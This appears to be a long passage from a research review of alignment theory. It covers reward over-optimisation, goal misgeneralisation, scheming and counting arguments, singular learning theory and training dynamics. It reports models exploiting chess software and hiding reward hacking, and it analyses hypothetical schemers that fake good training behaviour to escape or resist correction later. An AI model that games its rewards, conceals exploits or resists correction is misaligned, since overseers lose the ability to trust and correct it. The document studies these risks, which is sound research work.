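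A face that turns the path by an angle $\varphi$ can leave the path at an angle of up to $\varphi + \theta$ to the true reward. Once this exceeds 90°, the true reward may be falling. The developer can't see that directly but can see how quickly the proxy is rising, which depends on $\cos\varphi$. Because $\cos\varphi$ drops below $\sin\theta$ exactly when $\varphi + \theta$ passes 90°, the developer should stop as soon as

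$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R\|$$

where $\|R\|$ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise. If $\theta$ is 30°, a turn of 50° leaves the proxy rising at 64% of its fastest rate, and training can continue. A turn of 70° leaves it at 34%, below the limit of 50%, and training has to stop.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent moves around in. Without the rule, the true reward ended below an earlier peak in 19.3% of their experiments, and with the rule this never happened. But stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule is pessimistic by design, stopping as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall, even if most of them would still rise.

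The proof also depends on the angle $\theta$. If the real angle is larger than the developer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. For a chatbot, the developer would also have to estimate how often the chatbot gives each possible answer in each possible conversation, which sampling can do only roughly.

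### Small errors and heavy tails

High accuracy in a reward model doesn't guarantee a small angle between it and the true reward. Suppose a reward model's scores are wrong by only 0.001 on average over its data. Its scores could still be 10 points too high for a kind of answer that makes up one in 10,000 of the data, since 10 divided by 10,000 is 0.001. A language model trained on this reward may learn to give that kind of answer every time. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a low enough average error does guarantee a small loss of true reward, but that for any fixed error there are data distributions for which the loss can be large.

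Developers therefore often penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, averaged over the new model's answers. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ under the old model, a new model with divergence $K$ can raise the average score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so a small divergence allows only a small gain in score, whether or not the answers have actually improved.

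This protection depends on extreme scores being very rare. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than *t* is $1/t^2$, so that one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. A new model gives such an answer once in 10,000 uses and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Its average score rises by at least 100, while its divergence from the old model is less than 0.002. With normally distributed scores, the same divergence would allow a gain of at most 0.06 standard deviations. The developer would see a large rise in the average score from a tiny change to the model, even though hardly any answers would be better.

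Statisticians call such an error distribution heavy-tailed. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores under a divergence penalty with no more true utility than the starting model. With light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, loosening the penalty raises true utility. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, which is reassuring, but other kinds of reward may not. For example, a bug in a scoring program could easily give one strange answer an enormous score.

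### Measuring the decline

Nobody had carefully measured over-optimisation of reward models before 2022, because it would have taken too many human judgements. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised language models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

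They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* selection generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, which gives a divergence of about $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The other method was reinforcement learning. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

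The constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues think noise mainly lowers $\alpha$, while $\beta$ comes mainly from answers unlike the reward model's training data.

For illustration, take best-of-*n* with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25:

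| *n* | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Choosing from 100 answers instead of 1,400 still gives 94% of the best possible gain, so a developer who isn't sure where the peak lies can stop well before it without losing much. The last row shows only what the formula predicts, because nobody could generate so many answers.

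Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, then checked that it held up to 60,000. This tested a real prediction, though *d* only rises from about 2.4 to 3.2 over that range. The reinforcement learning formula is harder to use because its peak, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, is more sensitive to $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves this peak from 2.7 to 4.5, but moves the best-of-*n* peak only from 1 to 1.25. A modest error in the fit could therefore lead to reinforcement learning training far past the best point.

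Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for other sizes. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Penalising divergence in reinforcement learning acted like stopping early and didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their hyperparameters. Reinforcement learning also diverged much further than best-of-*n* for a similar effect, so a safe divergence limit for one method can't be applied to the other.

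*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The study measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far one can optimise with a given amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to express in a neat formula. They assumed that true rewards follow a normal distribution and proved that the gain can't exceed

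$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the divergence *K* passes the logarithm, moving further away cannot raise this limit. The divergence should therefore grow with $\log M$, and for best-of-*n* this means that ten times more comparisons justify choosing among about ten times more answers. The gain itself grows far more slowly.

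Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which accounted for 99.2% of the variation with the smallest proxy and noiseless labels. Plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, so the two fit those data almost equally well, though statistical tests favoured the square root for the larger proxies. They selected or reweighted answers from an existing language model rather than training one against the proxies, and they left human judgements to future work.

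### Choosing when to stop

A developer could use each of these results in a different way:

| Result | What the developer must know | Help with stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, with Neth's condition | Which valued features the proxy omits, and how bad their loss would be | A reason not to optimise to the end, but no stopping point |
| Skalse and colleagues | Which policies are possible | A reason not to look for a proxy that is always safe |
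| Karwowski and colleagues | The largest angle between proxy and true reward | A stopping point that is safe in the worst case |
| Aouad and colleagues | The spread of true rewards and the amount of relevant data | A rough limit on divergence |
| Gao and colleagues | The true reward at several points | An estimated peak for one method and reward model |

The quantities in the middle column are hard to get for a system in real use. A developer who could calculate the angle between the proxy and the true reward would already know a lot about the true reward. The measured curve has a similar problem because fitting it requires trustworthy scores, but only for a sample of answers, which a developer can pay experts to score.

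The sample of ratings has to be large. In the best-of-*n* example, going from 1,400 answers to 60,000 lowers the true reward by 0.09. If the quality of individual answers has a standard deviation of 1, then with 1,000 ratings at each setting the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.045, just small enough to detect the fall. With 100 ratings at each setting, the standard error is 0.14, and chance could easily hide the fall. Averaging the ratings would also miss a rare disastrous answer.

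Experts can be wrong in the same direction as the reward. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. Their gold model could not capture this kind of failure, because their experiment defined its scores as correct. Neth adds that harm may appear long after the optimisation that caused it, and that a decline may have another cause. A developer who plans to stop at the first sign of decline may therefore stop too late, or for the wrong reason.

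### Frontier models and the case for a limit

The 2022 curves come from models that were too weak to manipulate their reward on purpose, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. More recent models do find ways to exploit their rewards. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes a test in which researchers told reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess program. When the program was too strong to beat fairly, the models often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win. Neth cites 2025 research in which language models exploited rewards in coding and problem-solving tasks and hid that they were doing so. None of these observations tracks true reward over the course of training, so they don't show when more training began to do harm.

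Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems. They argue that training never satisfies its objective exactly, because models, data and computing power are finite, and that no formal objective fully captures what people want. They cite theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka showing that strong optimisation can become useless or harmful if the gap between the proxy being optimised and the intended goal has a heavier tail than the goal. Developers cannot know those tails beforehand, so they cannot know where the harm will begin. For systems that act on their own, Maier and colleagues expect the harm to be a loss of control, since staying in operation and resisting correction are useful for almost any goal. They propose stopping optimisation early, with a safety margin, or limiting the size of the model.

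Maier and colleagues make a good case for caution, but several steps are weaker than their conclusion requires. They acknowledge that the theorems about tails cover particular families of distributions, and their claim that harmful tails are the plausible default for general-purpose systems is a judgement rather than a result. Kwa and colleagues' measurements of reward models were evidence against that claim. Maier and colleagues also cite philosophers who dispute that most goals lead a system to resist correction. Finally, developers who can't locate the turning point before a run may still notice it during the run, though Neth describes the difficulties of doing so.

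The argument also assumes that two kinds of error add up. Stopping early is a deliberate failure to reach the optimum of the training objective. Maier and colleagues count that failure among the reasons a system will not do what its designers intended, but it can protect people if the objective itself is wrong.

A limit would also need a unit, and divergence is a poor one because different training methods use it so differently. Nobody can say how large the safety margin should be without knowing where harm begins. When Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one did not over-optimise more, and the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. This result doesn't support a cap on model size, although a cap would be easy to check. But two sizes are too few to rule out a trend, and neither model was capable of the exploits that stronger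 models have found since.

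## Judging which of several possible solutions training will find

A system can pursue the wrong thing even if its reward is exactly right, because several solutions may fit the training data equally well. The solution a run produces depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others.

Ordinary test scores may not show which solution a run has found. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

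### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin. In the original version, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the coin is always at the far right and is the only source of reward. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the far right, but they generally ignored the coin.

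This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, like the doors and red objects in the maze example. To distinguish this from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare whether an agent's movements are better explained by seeking some reward or by following a fixed rule. They call the failure goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little of the true reward and reward-seeking is the better explanation. In a small grid world, the probability of reward-seeking was 0.9999 for a policy that kept returning to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

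Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time, but a baseline agent collected it 55.50% of the time. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agents might have learned to head for the wall beside the coin rather than to "go right", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. But training had used both an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the same training had produced different proxies in the actor and the critic.

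The researchers largely fixed the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, after which the agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position over larger and larger areas, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

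The two goals don't have to match perfectly in training for this to happen. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and worth collecting. When later given twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

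### Why training might produce a planner

An agent that has learned to move right may have only a set of habits. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, in which the network itself searches for good plans. The case for expecting such networks is still mainly theoretical.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour internal search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training supplies *P* bits and the system will face *N* kinds of situation, each needing a different response. Training can build ready-made rules, but must then divide its effort among all *N*. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search procedure that contributes *x* bits in whatever situation comes up. The total for each situation is

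$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 20 bits to build, so training can build at most 50 bits of search. With 10 kinds of situation, rules alone provide 100 bits for each kind and search alone provides 50. With 100 kinds, rules provide only 10 bits for each, but search still provides 50. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions.

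They also argue that search can be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A general path-finding program may take less space to write down than the turns needed to get through one long maze, so a training method that strongly favours short descriptions might find the general program even if training used only one maze. A preference for fast computation has the opposite effect, because looking up a stored rule usually takes less time than searching. Gradient descent works by small improvements, so it may also never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

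### Scheming: counting, simplicity and speed

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the more worrying possibility of a "schemer", a system that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Such a system would have to understand that it is in training, care about something beyond the current training episode, and expect that performing well now will help it get what it wants later. In the maze, a schemer that wanted red objects might go to every blue door during training because it expected to be free to collect them afterwards.

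Carlsmith's basic reason for concern is a counting argument. If scheming is a good strategy, a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme and so to perform well in training, whereas a system that performs well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. In a strict version of the argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer because schemers are more numerous. He prefers a hazier version, in which the many ways to become a schemer give the possibility substantial weight unless there is some reason training would not produce them.

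The simplicity argument also starts from the idea that almost any goal will do for a schemer, so training could find a very simple one. Carlsmith gives this little extra weight because both kinds of system have to represent ideas such as honesty and human values in detail. A schemer can therefore be simpler only in the part that turns one of these ideas into a motive.

A schemer is at a disadvantage in speed because it has to work out why good performance serves its real goal and watch for chances to escape. This extra reasoning could lower its score. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of having a simpler goal. Developers could also increase the disadvantage, for example by putting models under time pressure or making them reason in text that people can read.

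Scheming may also fail as a strategy, because training could keep changing the system's goals even while it behaves as its developers want. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is goal-directed, somewhat more capable than humans and aware of its situation, and that developers train with standard methods on long real-world tasks. He bases this estimate on personal judgement rather than on measurements of how often training finds each kind of goal.

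### A parody of the counting argument

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. A network that has learned a general rule must give specific answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised its training data can answer them in any way. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to generalise, so by that reasoning we should expect training to produce a memoriser.

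A network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition learned to generalise, even though almost all the functions that get those examples right fail on new problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits.

Ordinary training found a good solution even though bad ones were available. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained classifiers to do well on the training data and badly on new data. They found many such networks close to the one that ordinary training reached. The bad networks scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%, while the ordinary one scored 98.5%.

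Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "scheming" and "not scheming", scheming gets 50%, however many goals there are.

They also doubt that a trained system has a separate goal that training could set at random, because they see a goal as a summary of patterns in behaviour. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Its internal objective is to lower that rating. With a very large number of plans to choose from, it would probably find some that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating. It would not necessarily blackmail the hospital's managers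 to reduce lawsuits. The example is a fair warning against reading too much into the word "objective", although the planner would still do harm by leaving patients without surgery.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody is a strong objection to counting functions as if they were equally likely, but it doesn't justify so low a number, because refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. The parody is also mainly about generalising to new examples of a familiar kind. The CoinRun agents did this well, handling levels they had never seen, but they still ran past the coin.

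### Counting parameter settings instead of functions

In the discussion that followed, Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper, answered that one should count parameter settings, not functions. Suppose a network's parameters hold 1,000 bits. If a general rule for addition takes 100 bits, the other 900 can have any value, so $2^{900}$ settings all compute the same function. If a table of the training answers takes 600 bits, the remaining 400 determine the answers to new problems, which allows $2^{400}$ memorising functions with only one setting each. The general rule then has $2^{500}$ times as many settings as all the memorising functions combined, so by this count the network should generalise.

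The same method gives no clear answer about scheming. Suppose an honest system needs 50 bits to specify its goal and a schemer can leave those bits free. That alone would give schemers $2^{50}$ times as many settings. But if planning and concealment take 60 extra bits, schemers have about a thousandth as many settings as honest systems, and if they take 40, about 1,000 times as many. Nobody knows the real numbers. A later reply to the essay points out that a very capable system would already have the machinery for planning, so scheming would take fewer extra bits.

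It is also unclear whether a count of bits describes neural networks. Belrose is studying the sense in which they favour simple functions, and would be "shocked" if it had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) states the general form of these arguments, including the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Inductive bias could be such a reason, so settling the argument requires evidence about that bias.

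### When a less accurate solution wins

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, makes this kind of counting precise for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner gives every setting of the parameters a starting probability, rather than picking one setting, and then raises or lowers each probability according to how well that setting predicts the data. After *n* examples, a setting with average loss *L* has a weight proportional to $e^{-nL}$.

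Now consider a region of similar settings whose lowest loss is *L*. With *n* examples, the settings that matter are those whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the lowest. Their volume shrinks roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ depends on the shape of the region. The region's total weight is therefore about $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

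The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

$\lambda$ measures complexity by how precisely the parameters have to be set. If the loss rises as $w^2$ around the minimum, $w$ has to be within $n^{-1/2}$ of it, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss rises as $w^4$, the basin is flatter, so $w$ only has to be within $n^{-1/4}$, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. A network with billions of parameters can therefore have a $\lambda$ of 100, the same as 200 precisely determined parameters would give.

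Suppose an intended solution has a loss of 0.010 and a $\lambda$ of 100, while a shortcut has a loss of 0.011 and a $\lambda$ of 50:

| Examples | Free energy, intended solution | Free energy, shortcut | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,021 | 571 | Shortcut |
| 100,000 | 2,151 | 1,676 | Shortcut |
| 671,000 | 8,052 | 8,052 | Equal |
| 1,000,000 | 11,382 | 11,691 | Intended solution |

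The preference flips when $n/\ln n$ equals the difference in $\lambda$ divided by the difference in loss, which here is 50/0.001 = 50,000. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. Between about 5,000 examples before the flip and about 5,000 after it, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the shortcut to 100 to 1 against it.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this result to argue that a perfect specification may not be enough. They imagine a constitution and thousands of pages of rules that single out one correct behaviour. Training could still find a shortcut that complies in most cases, if the shortcut is simpler than the correct behaviour and the data are limited.

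The formula also suggests why a few well-chosen examples can matter so much. If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the formula favours the simpler one at every *n*, and by a larger margin as more data of the same kind is added. Suppose instead that 2% of the examples distinguish the two, and the shortcut's loss is 0.05 higher on each of those. Its average loss is then 0.001 higher, as in the table. Raising the share to 4% doubles the difference and moves the flip from 671,000 examples to about 317,000. This resembles what happened in CoinRun, but the formula doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions change the data.

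### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point rather than weighing all possible settings, and it may stop at a setting that has low probability under the Bayesian posterior. The free energy also has no term for the step size, even though the step size limits how sharp a solution gradient descent can settle in.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' most direct evidence for a connection is a 2025 study by Liam Carroll and others, in which small Transformers had to work out a linear relationship from examples in their input. One possible solution works for linear relationships in general, while another relies on memorising the ones used in training. The networks first approached the general solution and later moved to the memorising one, which had a higher estimated $\lambda$. A Bayesian learner would make the same switch as it saw more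 data.

This supports the theory on the order of events but not on their timing. The experiment used training steps in place of the number of examples, and no known rule converts one into the other, so the 671,000 above can't be read as a number of steps. The result also comes from one artificial task in which the researchers already knew both solutions. In a large model, they would first have to identify the rival solutions and then estimate $\lambda$ for each, which is a separate measurement problem.

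### What experiments show about inductive bias

Besides favouring simple patterns, neural networks often learn patterns in a regular order. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe small language models that learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer sequences, and then more complex structures such as matching brackets. Networks simple enough to analyse fully first learn the patterns that explain most of the variation in the data. The researchers argue that patterns in the data shape a model's internal computations, which in turn determine how it behaves on new inputs. Most current methods for making models safe, including training on human preferences, change the data or feedback, so they control those computations only indirectly.

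Knowing that training favours simplicity is often not enough to predict which solution it will find. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape both seem like simple features, so it is hard to see how the designers could have predicted which one the agent would follow from a general preference for simplicity.

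In some cases chance strongly affects which solution training finds, and in others it has little effect. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin whichever random seed the researchers used, but the BERT models differed widely even though they trained on the same data. An experimenter who trains only one model can't tell how much chance affected the result.

Switching optimisers, like changing the step size, may lead training to a different solution. In 2025, Razvan Pascanu and colleagues argued that researchers had judged optimisers mainly by speed and paid much less attention to how they change the kind of solution a network learns. If they are right, a laboratory that switches to a faster optimiser can't assume it will get the same model sooner, and evidence about the old model's behaviour might not carry over to the new one.

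Belrose and Pope believe the known biases count against scheming. Networks tend to prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. They add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. The point about depth is weaker for today's models, which can write out long chains of reasoning instead of completing them in one pass through the network. The preference for gradual change is better evidence, but changing a few words can greatly change the meaning, and we can't tell from the bias they describe which kind of change matters.

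### Predicting a system's goals

No current theory can predict a system's goals from a description of its training run. Langosco and colleagues left for future work the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn. Simon and colleagues hope that their theory will eventually provide rigorous foundations for safety work, but it is meant to predict averages, and a system's goal in an unfamiliar situation is a much finer detail. Researchers can use singular learning theory to compare two solutions once they have identified them and measured their loss and complexity, but the theory doesn't give them a list of all the solutions worth comparing.

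Designers can still make useful predictions in particular cases. They can list the goals that would earn the same reward, add training examples that separate them, and test the system in new situations where the goals conflict. This worked for CoinRun because the designers knew the coin was always at the end of the level during training. For a system that millions of people use in different ways, the list would be much longer and almost certainly incomplete.

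This approach also assumes that a system with the wrong goal will show it when that goal conflicts with the intended one. A schemer playing CoinRun would collect the coin wherever the designers put it, as long as it believed it was in training. Moving the coin would not raise its loss, so training on the extra examples would not directly favour an honest agent over it.

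## Measuring how behaviour develops during training

Designers who can't predict which solution a training run will find can still watch it form. The average loss is a poor guide, because it may barely change while the network changes how it works. Researchers who study training dynamics measure other things, hoping to detect a behaviour, or the mechanism behind it, before training ends. They have found that important changes are often abrupt, and some develop undetected for a long time first. They made most of these discoveries by analysing runs that had already finished.

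### From checkpoints to causes

Researchers start with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular moments in training. If a change happens between two checkpoints, researchers cannot tell whether it was gradual or sudden. They then measure something on each copy, such as accuracy on a task or the activity of some part of the network. An untrained network is a useful control. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which two popular interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so a method can seem to find structure that training did not create.

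The loss is more informative when researchers split it by type of example. Suppose 2% of the examples need a certain skill, and the loss on them falls from 3 to 1 within a few hundred steps. This lowers the average loss by only 0.04, which is easy to miss in a noisy curve. Repeating the run with other random seeds shows how much the change and its timing depend on chance.

Two things that change together may both result from a third, so the last step is to alter the suspected cause. Biderman and colleagues describe how Angelica Chen and others noticed that language models suddenly developed an internal structure for syntax before their grammar improved. Chen's group changed when this structure appeared and confirmed that it caused the later improvement.

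### Why steady training can produce sudden change

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that gradient descent can produce a sudden change without an outside cause, such as a new step size, even though it takes small steps. They solved the training dynamics of a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear units. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but it learns differently because training adjusts two sets of weights that multiply each other.

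Saxe and colleagues split the relationship between inputs and outputs into components, each with a strength *s* that one can calculate from the data. Let *a* be the strength that the network has learned so far for one component. It is the product of a weight in each layer, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. While both are tiny, both grow slowly, but as they grow they speed each other up. In suitable units of time,

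$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value and $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which *a* reaches half of *s*. Growth is exponential at first and stops as *a* approaches *s*. If two components with strengths 4 and 1 both start at 0.001, they develop like this (the loss is half the sum of the squared errors):

| Time | Learned strength (of 4) | Learned strength (of 1) | Loss |
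|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The strong component reaches half its strength at time 1.04 and the weak one at 3.45. At time 2 the network seems to have learned almost nothing about the weak component, although its learned strength has grown about 50-fold. Smaller starting weights delay the rise but don't slow it. If the weak component starts at 0.000001, it reaches half its strength at 6.91, twice as late, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2 units of time.

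The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights arranged so that the components don't interfere. Saxe and colleagues found that it was also a reasonable approximation for small random starting weights, and for a network with nonlinear units on the same task, though they warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task. Within those limits, a designer can calculate before training begins when a sudden change will come, which is very hard to do for any realistic network.

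### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change in language models is the formation of induction heads. A Transformer's attention mechanism consists of many heads, each comparing tokens in its own way. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If "leys" followed "Durs" earlier in a text, the head makes the model more likely to predict "leys" the next time "Durs" appears. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the position after it, so an ordinary Transformer needs at least two layers to form induction heads.

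Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 Transformers over the course of training. They measured in-context learning, or how much better a model predicts when it has more preceding text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never formed them and never gained much in-context learning.

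The changes appeared as a small bump in the average loss, but losses on single tokens showed which predictions had improved and which had worsened. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

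To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that a head could use the preceding token without relying on another layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning.

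The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational and rests on about 15 checkpoints per model. If those were evenly spaced over 250 billion tokens, they would be about 17 billion tokens apart, and the whole transition could fall between two of them. Olsson and colleagues also point out that models may be learning to combine layers in general during the transition, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

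A mechanism may also stop mattering later in training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) removed the direct contribution of first-layer heads at successive checkpoints of a small model. Those heads helped early in training, but by the end removing their contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that large language models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. A developer who identifies the mechanism behind a behaviour at one checkpoint therefore has to check whether it still produces that behaviour at later ones.

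Some theoretical work addresses when induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a modified Transformer on a minimal task stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the induction head, and the time until it formed grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should roughly quadruple the time. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reports evidence for another source of delay. Its networks first predicted tokens by how often each had occurred in the context, and the availability of this simpler solution seemed to delay the better one, which uses pairs of tokens.

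### Grokking

In another case, the mechanism formed long before the behaviour changed. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small Transformers to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The networks soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

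Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in one finished network. It represents numbers as angles and uses trigonometric identities to add them. Each candidate answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b* then gets a score made up of terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer gives 1 in every term. An answer that is wrong by 8 gives 0.998 for *k* = 14, almost as good, but −0.990 for *k* = 35. With equal weights on the five terms, it scores 1.4 in total and the right answer scores 5. Removing any one of these frequencies from the network's output made it much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

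Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They calculated the restricted loss, using only the five frequencies, to see how well the general algorithm already worked. They also calculated the loss on the training pairs without those frequencies, called the excluded loss, which stays low while the network relies on memorised answers.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
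|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
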